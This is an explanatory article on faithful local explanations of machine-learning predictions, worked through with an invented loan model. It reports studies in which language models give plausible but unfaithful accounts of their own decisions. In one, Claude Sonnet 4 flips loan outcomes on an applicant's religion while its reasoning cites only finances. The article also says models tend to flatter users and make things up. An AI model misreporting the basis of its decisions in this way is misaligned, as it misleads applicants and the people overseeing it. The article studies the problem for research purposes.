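# Explaining a single model prediction with text, nearest examples or contrasts

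## What the three kinds of explanation are and what "faithful" means

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. A customer who asks why a bank's model turned down her application wants a local explanation, and a regulator who asks whether the model disadvantages young applicants wants a global one. Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 methods for language-processing models, and calls a method white-box if it uses the model's internal structure and black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs.

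A black-box method needs only query access to the explained model (the model that made the prediction), which means sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The explainer sees none of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the values it computes while producing an output) or gradients (how fast the output changes as those numbers change). Most people who use a commercial model are in this position. They can still offer a written reason, similar cases with the model's outputs on them, or a changed input that would have produced a different output.

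### An invented loan model

In this invented example, a lender's model takes three inputs: yearly income in thousands, years in the current job, and number of missed payments. It refuses anyone with 2 or more missed payments. It also refuses anyone whose income is under 30 and who has spent under 2 years in the job. It approves everyone else. The explainer can query the model but cannot see this rule. The reader knows the rule and can therefore tell a true explanation from a false one, which is rarely possible with a real model.

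Applicant A has an income of 28, 1 year in the job and 1 missed payment. The model refuses A on the second ground alone.

### The three kinds

A text explanation, or natural-language rationale, gives a reason for a prediction in ordinary language, such as "The model refused A because A earns under 30 and has held the job for under 2 years." A person or a second model can write one after studying the model's outputs. If the explained model is a language model, it can also write its own. Any explanation that the explained model produces is a self-explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes such reasons from chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, though people often read chain of thought as an explanation too.

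A nearest-example explanation consists of a few inputs similar to the one in question, each with the model's output. The explainer draws them from a pool, a stored set of inputs whose outputs are already recorded. For A, it might show two earlier applicants who both had 1 year in the job and 1 missed payment. The model refused the one with an income of 27 and approved the one with an income of 33. The explanation gives no reason, so the reader has to notice that the two differ only in income and conclude that income matters. The reader could easily miss that years in the job also matter, because both applicants have the same number.

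A contrastive explanation explains why a model gave one output rather than another. It usually takes the form of a counterfactual, which describes a changed version of the input, such as "If A's income had been 30, the model would have approved the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, during a dispute over whether European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A modern model can contain millions of interdependent variables, and their state is extremely hard to convey to a layperson. A counterfactual avoids this problem by describing how the decision depends on facts outside the model, such as an income. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) describes a refused applicant with an income of $30,000 and a balance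 of $200 who would have been approved with $35,000 and $400. The explainer finds this out purely by changing inputs and reading outputs.

*A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) classes both counterfactuals and nearest examples as example-based explanations, and distinguishes counterfactuals as the ones that show how the input would have to change to get another prediction. Another difference is that A's neighbours in the pool are real applicants, whereas there may never have been an applicant with A's exact details and an income of 30.

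### Scores, internals and training data

Feature-importance scores attach a number to each part of the input, such as each word of a text. They can often be computed with only query access, so they differ from the three kinds above in what the reader receives. One common score is the Shapley value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a version that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for loan refusals. This version starts from an approved reference applicant, switches the features one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and averages each switch's effect over every possible order. If the reference applicant has an income of 50, 5 years in the job and no missed payments, the refusal appears only once both income and years have switched to A's values, so each scores 0.5 and missed payments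 score 0. The scores identify the right features, but unlike a counterfactual, they do not show that raising either one alone by a little would have led to approval.

Other methods need more than query access. Mechanistic interpretability works backwards from a model's internal representations to the computation they carry out. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes a nearest-neighbour explanation that looks for neighbours among the model's activations, which an outsider cannot see. It also describes influence functions, which link a prediction to the training points that shaped it. These are easy to confuse with nearest-example explanations, but a nearest example only resembles the input and may not have been in the training data. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) combines the two ideas by finding the nearest training examples using features that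 the network extracts.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the explained model's prediction depends on, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of this difference in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they complain that researchers often confuse the two. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. If we instead asked people how they would decide and presented their answer as the model's reason, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

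For applicant A, the explanation "The model refused A because A had already missed a payment" is false. Given A's income and time in the job, the model refuses whether A has missed no payments or five. Yet the explanation is the sort of thing lenders say, and most readers would accept it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, however carefully they read it, because if they understood the model well enough to do so they would not need the explanation. Readers' approval therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case. The same concern applies to commercial lending. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must state the principal reasons, and Shanklin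 and colleagues quote the official interpretation of the rule, under which the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

Researchers disagree about what a faithful explanation has to match. Jacovi and Goldberg write of the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues write of its behaviour on a particular input. The second is easier to check for someone who can only query the model. Two sorting programs can return identical lists by different steps, as Lyu and colleagues note, so nobody could tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone. An outsider can still find out what a prediction depends on, meaning which changes to the input would alter it.

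An explanation must also make a definite claim before anyone can check it. "Because A's income is under 30" could mean that the refusal depends on income, which is true, since raising the income to 30 reverses the decision. It could also mean that a low income is enough for refusal, which is false, since the model approves an applicant with an income of 28, 5 years in the job and 1 missed payment. Shanklin and colleagues find the same ambiguity in explanations that pick out a set of input features, and argue that the explanation's use must determine which claim it makes. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because it is an approximation and loses information, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is and on which inputs.

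### Why a fluent reason can be false

The process that produces a text explanation doesn't tie it to the prediction. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns to produce what people would write. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt self-explanations. First, a language model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. Second, asking for an explanation can change the answer. Third, language models tend to agree with their users and make things up, so the text can be coherent but misleading. The first reason is an argument from how the models work, and some measurements support it while others count against it.

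In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the role of loan officer. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, received two applications with identical financial details that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning for the rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its reasoning for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither explanation cited religion, and each would seem plausible to a reader who saw it alone.

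The researchers collected one response for each version, so this pair could have flipped by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the wider result. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

That average effect is modest, but self-explanations can still help predict a model's behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how an explained model would behave, and self-explanations from the best-performing models corrected roughly a third of the incorrect predictions.

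### Why P rather than Q?

The third kind, contrastive explanation, takes its name from a type of question that philosophers studied before it was much used in machine learning. The philosopher Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts with a famine in India. A peasant may explain it by the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization by the government's failure to stock food. Both causes are real. The drought explains why there was famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Which cause explains the famine depends on the foil, the alternative that did not happen and that the questioner compares with what did.

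Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this work to AI researchers by reviewing more than 250 publications on explanation. People ask why when something surprises them, and the foil, which they often leave unspoken, is what they expected instead. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a bad answer to why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. Miller claims that people request only contrastive explanations. Some philosophers disagree and hold that plain curiosity produces questions with no foil. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* surveys the parallel debate about science, a debate that some regard as merely linguistic.

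For a refused applicant, the obvious foil is approval, but it narrows the question very little when the model has only two possible outputs, because "approved" just means "not refused". Comparing the applicant with a specific approved one narrows it more. Suppose the model refused applicant A but approved B, who matches A except for having 5 years in the job, and C, who matches A except for having an income of 45. The answer to "Why A and not B?" is time in the job, and the answer to "Why A and not C?" is income. Both are faithful explanations of the same refusal.

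Miller warns against a common confusion in the literature between the foil, which is a different outcome, and the counterfactual, which is a different cause. For A, "approved" is the foil, and "an income of 30" is a counterfactual that would have brought it about. Usage is not settled. *ReasonX* (2026), for instance, calls the changed input itself a "contrastive explanation".

Lipton also gives a reason why counterfactuals suit models so well. A doctor asked why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis, looks for a cause in Smith's history that is missing from Jones's. On Lipton's account, Jones stands in for Smith in a nearby possible world where Smith stayed well, a world no one can observe. With a model, anyone with query access can make the comparison directly by resubmitting A's application with one entry changed. A nearest example, like Jones, is only a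 stand-in for that altered case.

### How far apart two applicants are

If the model had approved A, A could have differed in several ways. The income might have been 30 or 300, or A might have spent 2 or 20 years in the job. Wachter and colleagues prefer the counterfactual that changes the values as little as possible, which they describe as the "closest possible world", but they leave open how to measure closeness. They add that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one, since some facts are easier to change than others.

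The loan example uses Gower's distance, which also serves on a table of house prices in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). Gower (1971), in *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, introduced the measure of similarity behind it. For each feature, take the difference between the two applicants and divide it by the feature's range; then average the results. With ranges of 100 for income, 10 for years in the job and 5 for missed payments, the distance is:

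distance = (income difference / 100 + years difference / 10 + missed-payments difference / 5) / 3

Identical applicants are at distance 0, and applicants at opposite ends of every range are at distance 1. Dividing by the range keeps income from dominating the other two features just because its numbers are bigger. It also makes a difference of one missed payment count as much as a difference of 20 thousand in income or 2 years in the job.

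That rate does not depend on the hidden rule. If A's income rises from 28 to 30, the new applicant is 0.02 / 3, or about 0.007, from A, and the model approves. If A's missed payment is removed instead, the new applicant is ten times as far from A, at about 0.067, and the model still refuses.

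## Choosing the question and sampling the model's behaviour

The lender's rule gives applicant A the same answer every time, but many models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the lender now sends each application and covering letter to a language model that replies "approve", "refuse" or "refer" (a loan officer should decide). The model has refused A, and someone has to explain why.

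The explainer should state the question, name the foil, say what the explanation will claim, and fix the prompt and settings before recording the model's outputs. An explainer who looks at the outputs first can choose a question and claim to fit them.

### The question and its foil

"Why did the model refuse A?" doesn't name a foil, and there are two here, approval and referral. Suppose the model approves applicants like A if their income is 30 or more, and refers them if the letter mentions a new permanent contract. Then the model refused A rather than approving them because their income is below 30, and refused rather than referred them because their letter doesn't mention such a contract. Jacovi and Goldberg make the general point in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). A foil is one particular alternative, so "anything but refusal" is too broad, and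 choosing a foil for a model with several possible outputs takes some thought.

If the explainer leaves out the foil, readers supply their own, and *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) warns that it may not be the one the explanation uses. It is safer to include the foil in the question, as in "Why did the model refuse A rather than approve A?"

Models that write free text have far more foils. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explains a model's choice of next word, for which every other word is a possible foil. It warns that testing changed inputs may become unmanageable with long inputs and so many foils. Its solution relies partly on gradients, which someone with only query access can't see. They can instead sort the outputs into a few groups, such as answers that recommend surgery and answers that don't, and explain why the output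 fell into one group rather than the other.

### What the explanation will claim

The question usually determines which kind of explanation to use. A rejected loan applicant who still wants the loan needs a counterfactual, which describes what would have led to approval. An auditor who suspects that the lender treated one applicant differently from similar ones needs nearest examples. A developer who wants a general hypothesis about a series of odd refusals needs a text explanation, because a sentence can name a reason, such as "short employment", that applies to many applicants.

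The explainer also makes different claims with each kind of explanation. With a counterfactual, the explainer claims that the model would approve one particular changed application. With nearest examples, the explainer claims only that certain inputs resemble A's and that the model gave certain outputs on them. A text explanation can contain almost any claim, so its writer has to say whether the prediction depends on the stated reason or whether that reason is enough by itself.

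### Fixing the prompt and the settings

The explainer should reuse the exact prompt and settings that produced the decision. One setting, the temperature, controls how often a language model picks less likely tokens (words or pieces of words). At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same answer.

In practice, a model can give different completions to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give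 a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling at the time. When the lab switched to routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical, but a customer can't make that change on a company's servers.

Most of this variation is in wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both at temperature 0, but outputs with different wording can give the same decision, such as a refusal. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the remaining variation at temperature 0 affects the few items for which the model scores two options almost equally. This is a problem for contrastive explanations, because the smallest change that gets the application approved tends to leave it close to such a tie.

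Many recent models don't offer a temperature setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) could not set one for GPT-5, so the researchers ran the model three times on 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. A stable average can therefore hide unstable individual results, which matters because a local explanation is about an individual result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature out. Developers can't switch off Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, and the model determines when and how much to reason, but they can choose one of five effort levels. The default is "high" for Claude Fable 5.2 and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5, so a script that switches between them without setting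 the level changes both the model and the effort level. The explainer should set the level explicitly and record it with the model's exact name, the prompt, the date and the full outputs.

Even where temperature 0 is available, it may misrepresent how the model behaves at the lender's settings. If the model replies in one word and refuses A in 55% of runs at those settings, it will refuse A nearly every time at temperature 0, which hides how close the decision was. *GYROval* (2026) relays a similar statistical warning, with a case study of true-or-false questions in which moving from temperature 1 to 0 shifted the expected result from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance of the estimate.

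### How many runs

Suppose the explainer runs A's application 20 times at the lender's settings and gets 20 refusals. If the true approval rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 20 times:

(1 − p)^20

This equals 5% when p is about 0.139. Any higher approval rate would produce 20 straight refusals less than one time in twenty, so the explainer can say with 95% confidence that the true approval rate is below about 14%. This is a one-sided bound, and it assumes that the runs are independent and that the provider didn't change the model partway through. More runs tighten it slowly:

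| Runs, all refusals | 95% upper bound on the approval rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty refusals are good evidence that the model usually refuses A, but not that it always does. A model that approved A one time in ten would still refuse it twenty times in a row 12% of the time.

Comparing two inputs is harder. Suppose the model refuses the original application in 11 of 20 runs and a changed version in 9 of 20. This does not show that the output flipped, even though the majority moved from refusal to approval. If the model refused both versions exactly half the time, a gap of two or more refusals would still appear in about 64% of such comparisons. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true refusal rates of 55% and 45%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires around 390 runs of each version.

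With 20 runs before the change and 20 after it, a drop from 14 refusals to 6 is statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, at 5%), but a drop from 13 to 7 isn't. Showing that the model's usual answer reversed takes a slightly larger drop, because each set of runs has to rule out an even split separately. A fair coin lands heads 14 or more times in 20 about 6% of the time, and 15 or more times about 2% of the time. The explainer therefore needs at least 15 refusals before the change and at least 15 approvals after it. Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise faithfulness tests that rely on single runs for ignoring variation between runs.

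Testing many changes also raises the risk of a false positive. An explainer who tests 20 useless changes, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work. Rerunning the winning change and counting only the new runs corrects for this.

When the output is a paragraph of advice, there are no refusals to count. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) instead sample many answers to the original input and many to an input with one token swapped for a close neighbour. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" count as nearly the same. Then they measure how similar the original answers are to one another and to the answers after the swap. They count the swap as having an effect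 only if these two similarities differ by more than chance allows. In one example, a request for legal advice, the answers were sensitive to the person's name. The paper illustrates the method but doesn't compare it with rival methods.

Repeated runs multiply the cost. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to the Anthropic guide, so an application of 1,000 tokens with 500 tokens of output costs about 3 cents to run once and 56 cents to run 20 times. Nearest examples need no further runs if the lender has kept the model's past outputs. Otherwise, running a pool of 500 applications 20 times each takes 10,000 runs and costs about $280. A contrastive explanation that tries 10 changes takes 200 runs and costs about $5.60. The explainer can reduce this by trying each change once and repeating only the promising ones, but may then miss a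 change that usually works and happens to fail on its first run. A model can write a text explanation in a single run, but checking it requires running changed inputs, which adds a cost like that of the contrastive method.

### Deleting, rewriting or drawing real records

Most tests require inputs close to the original. The simplest way to make them from a text is to delete words. LIME, a widely used scoring method from 2016, deletes random sets of words and runs the model on each resulting text. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which words remain, and uses the weights as importance scores.

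Deletion turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". The explained model learned from ordinary sentences, so its output on fragments is weak evidence of how it treats sentences. When the output changes, the deleted word may have mattered, or the shortened input may have been unlike the training data. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAR, a procedure that tries to separate these two causes by retraining the model on the damaged inputs. Someone with only query access can't retrain the model. A later method, ROAD, fills the gaps instead, after its developers found that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the right answer. Deleting values from tables also creates unfamiliar inputs. If the explainer blanks out A's income, the model's output shows how it treats forms with a missing income, but A's form included an income.

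A language model can fill the gaps with fluent text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's weighted sum but replaces deletion with rewriting. For each text, it chooses 20 sets of words to replace, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes one new text for each set, leaving all the other words unchanged. Half the replacements aim to keep the predicted label and half aim to change it. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets the language model paraphrase freely, which can alter tone, grammar and vocabulary together, so nobody can tell which alteration changed the output.

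The researchers explained 150 predictions by classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 language model, with 50 each on film-review sentiment, hate speech and grammatical acceptability. They measured each method's ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a word human annotators marked as important above one they didn't. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
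| LIME (deletes words) | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (estimates Shapley values by deletion) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients (needs the model's internals) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrase) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM (controlled rewriting) | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three, though 0.598 isn't far above chance. On a second measure, which is more sensitive to whether the top-scored words are the marked ones, Integrated Gradients beat it on sentiment (0.483 to 0.425) and narrowly on hate speech.

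These figures measure plausibility, meaning agreement with people, and don't show that the scores are faithful to the classifier. The researchers kept only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, where its reasons are most likely to match people's. Their method also tends to replace words that look important in advance, such as strong sentiment words, and they refined its instructions on separate texts with marked words. Both choices could bring the scores closer to human judgement without making them more faithful. The case against broken text doesn't depend on the table, but the table doesn't show how much fluent text improves faithfulness.

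Rewriting also has practical limits. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) found that language-model rewrites read naturally but often failed to change the classifier's output.

The rewriter also needs to know what to leave unchanged. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) prompts a language model to change one concept in a text, such as a review's opinion of the service, and to hold fixed any other concept that influences both the changed concept and the outcome. The effects of the changed concept must be free to change too. If a rewriter raises A's income in the covering letter, it should leave A's age alone, since age affects both income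 and creditworthiness, but it should let A's monthly savings rise with the income.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* took its counterfactuals from real tables. Using real records avoids invented text, so every example is natural. But the explainer can't choose how a real application differs from A's, and the closest one in a small pool may differ in income, job and payment history at once. For a table with a few columns, editing one entry and rerunning the model is usually better, provided the result describes a possible person. For long texts, controlled rewriting is the best of the three methods if a person checks that each rewrite changed only what it was meant to change.

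### Why the test must fit the claim

Two common tests of faithfulness apply to an explanation that picks out a set R of words or features as the reason for a prediction. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on input x. Shanklin and colleagues state the tests as:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the selected features R should preserve the prediction on their own, and high comprehensiveness, because the predicted score should fall sharply without R. The two tests disagree in the following constructed example. A model has four features and a score of 20 on the full input (dividing by 20 makes this a probability). Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations each assign a number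 to every feature and select the two features with the highest numbers. A third criterion, infidelity, is the average squared difference between those numbers and the actual drops.

| Features picked out | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Infidelity (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 | 28 |

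The explanation that picks out features 2 and 3 does better on sufficiency than the one that picks out features 3 and 4, but worse on comprehensiveness. The explanation that matches every single-feature drop exactly comes last on both. These results are compatible because the metrics test different claims. Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough for the prediction, comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them, and infidelity tests whether the explanation's numbers predict the effect of changing each feature.

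Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight published criteria in this way and conclude that an evaluator must justify the choice among them by the explanation's purpose. Their analysis covers feature scores and selected input words, and they say only that a similar one may extend to counterfactuals. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) adds that a test should change the inputs that the explanation is about and then remeasure the quantity specified in the explanation. If the explanation is about whether the model refuses A, a change in the wording of the refusal is not evidence for or against it. An evaluator who can choose the test can also choose one that favours the explanation, which is another reason to fix the claim before seeing any outputs.

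### Credit-refusal notices

Lenders in the United States face this choice because the law requires them to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The requirement dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule's official interpretation doesn't require the creditor to say how a factor counted against the applicant, and it prescribes no single method for selecting the reasons. One method it gives as an example is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or just above the passing score. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the underlying requirement still stands.

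The Wells Fargo procedure uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the refused applicant and an approved reference applicant, who serves as the foil. Shanklin and colleagues examine two choices in this procedure, the first being which reference to use. The published illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one who only just qualifies, because the notice should tell people where they fell short of approval, and a comparison with an excellent applicant may pick out weaknesses that didn't cause the refusal.

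The second choice is how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

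Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone works in that case but fails in another. Applicant D has an income of 28, 1 year in the job and 3 missed payments, so the lender's original rule refuses D on both of its grounds. Raising only the income doesn't reverse the refusal, and neither does clearing only the missed payments, so by this method no factor explains it.

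## Writing a text explanation

A ranking of single factors can't explain applicant D's refusal, but a sentence can: "The missed payments were enough to refuse D, and so was the low income together with the short time in the job." Ordinary language can describe almost any way a prediction depends on its inputs. But a writer can just as easily give a reason that had nothing to do with the prediction, so the value of a text explanation as evidence depends on how the writer produced it.

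In the running example, the lender's language model has refused applicant A, who has an income of 28, 1 year in the job and 1 missed payment. When the lender asks for a reason, the model writes "Refused because of the missed payment." The lender can check whether this is true only by changing that entry and rerunning the model. Even before that test, the prompt affects what the sentence means and how much weight it deserves.

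### Before or after the answer

The simplest order is answer then reason:

> Read this application and covering letter. Reply "approve", "refuse" or "refer". Then explain your reply in one sentence.

The model writes the reason after the word "refuse", so the reason can't have influenced the decision, but it may still accurately describe what the decision depended on. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, call this kind of accuracy explanatory faithfulness. They contrast it with causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the written reasoning, so only text written before the answer can have it. The model's mention of the missed payment is weak evidence that the decision depended on it. The model is continuing a text in which a lender has just refused someone with a missed payment, so it would be likely to mention it whether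 or not the payment mattered.

The lender can also ask for the reason first:

> Read this application and covering letter. Write one sentence giving the main reason for or against the loan. Then reply "approve", "refuse" or "refer".

Now the reason is part of the input when the model produces its decision, so it could affect the decision, but that doesn't show that it did. The income alone may already have made refusal nearly certain, whatever reason the model gave.

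Asking for the reason first also creates a new decision, possibly a different one. If the lender's original prompt asked for one word, a reason-first prompt explains what the model does under the new prompt. For a decision already on file, the explainer should supply the original prompt and reply, and then ask:

> You replied "refuse" to the application above. In at most two sentences, explain why you refused it rather than approving it. Mention an entry only if changing it would have changed your reply.

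The last instruction makes clear what the text claims, but doesn't make the text any truer. "Because of the missed payment" then means that the model would have approved A without the missed payment, not merely that missed payments count against applicants.

A full chain of thought is a longer version of reason then answer. The researchers behind *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) elicited it with the common phrase "Let's think step by step" and instructions for formatting the final answer. For the loan, the prompt could be:

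> Work through this application step by step. Finish with a line containing only "approve", "refuse" or "refer".

If the covering letter lists several debts, the model may need to write down their total before comparing it with A's income, and its answer may then depend on that written total. A simple refusal needs no such working. A chain of thought also tends to go through every entry in turn, so its discussion of the missed payment is little evidence of whether the payment decided the answer. Still, Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* that chains of thought helped a second model predict the first model's answers better than reasons given after the answer did.

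### Who writes it

The cheapest way to get a text explanation is to ask the explained model itself, which might also have information about itself that other models lack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training models to answer questions about a fixed target model. Some questions were about the target's internals, and others were about whether its answer would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were missing, which anyone with query access can measure. On both kinds, a copy of the target generally learned to explain it better than a different model did. For questions about what activates particular internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, another language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74.1.

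This is some evidence that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, but the gaps are modest and appeared after training. Li and colleagues found that models often can't give such explanations without that training, so the result lends little support to an untrained model's account of why it refused A.

A second model has no such advantage, and its text is only as good as the information it receives. If it sees only A's application and the word "refuse", it can do no more than guess why a lender might refuse. It can do better with a record of the explained model's behaviour:

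> Here are 40 loan applications and a model's decision on each. Using only these decisions, state in one sentence what would have had to be different for the model to approve applicant A.

The explanation summarises observed outputs, which may not show what led to a prediction. If every listed applicant with an income under 30 also has a missed payment, the writer can't tell whether the low income or the missed payment led to the refusals.

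The third kind of writer is a template. Hong and Roth started with a method that changes parts of the input, measures the effect on the output and ranks the parts by importance. They put the top-ranked parts into fixed wording, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". For A, a template could read:

> The model's refusal depended most on [factor 1] and [factor 2].

A's Shapley scores were equal for income and years in the job and zero for missed payments, so this template produces "The model's refusal depended most on income and years in the job." The template can cite the missed payment only if its score is not zero, but it is only as faithful as the scores and leaves out whatever they leave out. Hong and Roth also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the selected evidence as a smoother sentence, with instructions to add nothing, but the plain template that quoted whole sentences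 was more useful for predicting the model's answers.

### Learning from human reasons

Much of the work on generating explanations began with models that learned from human-written ones. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers saw a pair with its correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential and wrote an explanation using them. One worker explained the contradiction between an adult who "holds a stick" and an adult walking away "empty-handed" by pointing out that holding a stick means using one's hands.

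Camburu and colleagues then trained networks in both orders. The first network predicted a label and then generated an explanation for it. Generating explanations barely reduced accuracy, which was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same design without them. But when the researchers graded the first 100 test cases, only about 35% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were right. In the second design, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone. The best version was less accurate, at 81.71%, but about 64% of its explanations were right.

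In the second design, the label does depend on the text, and Camburu and colleagues concluded that its correct labels were more likely to rest on the right reasons. That conclusion doesn't follow for the network that wrote the text. A network that read only an explanation recovered the label 96.83% of the time, so the writing network could have chosen a label for bad reasons and then written a sentence to match.

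A network can get many of this dataset's labels right for bad reasons. Words such as "sleeping" and "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions, and an earlier study had found that a network could get 67% of the labels right without seeing the first sentence. Camburu and colleagues found that a network that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right but fewer than 7 of 100 explanations. This shows that good explanations are hard to write without reading both sentences, but not that a network that writes good explanations also uses them to choose its labels.

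This kind of training teaches a network to write plausible explanations because nothing in it depends on how the network makes its predictions. The workers explained why a label was correct, training rewarded the network for reproducing their words, and the graders checked whether the text justified the label. If a network labels a pair as a contradiction because it contains "sleeping", it would do better in training by describing a clash of meaning than by mentioning that word. Similarly, a model that has learned from many human accounts of refused loans can easily write "because of the missed payment", whatever its own decision depended on.

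### How long it should be

Siegel and colleagues studied explanation length in 75 models from 13 families. They told the instruction-following models, "Your explanation should be" followed by "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive", or gave no instruction about length. They then inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question and checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. One question asked whether a text about a man sweeping the ground near a building implied that he was outdoors. Qwen2.5 72B answered "neutral" with a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", the model switched to "yes" with a probability of 93.8%, and its explanation cited only the sweeping.

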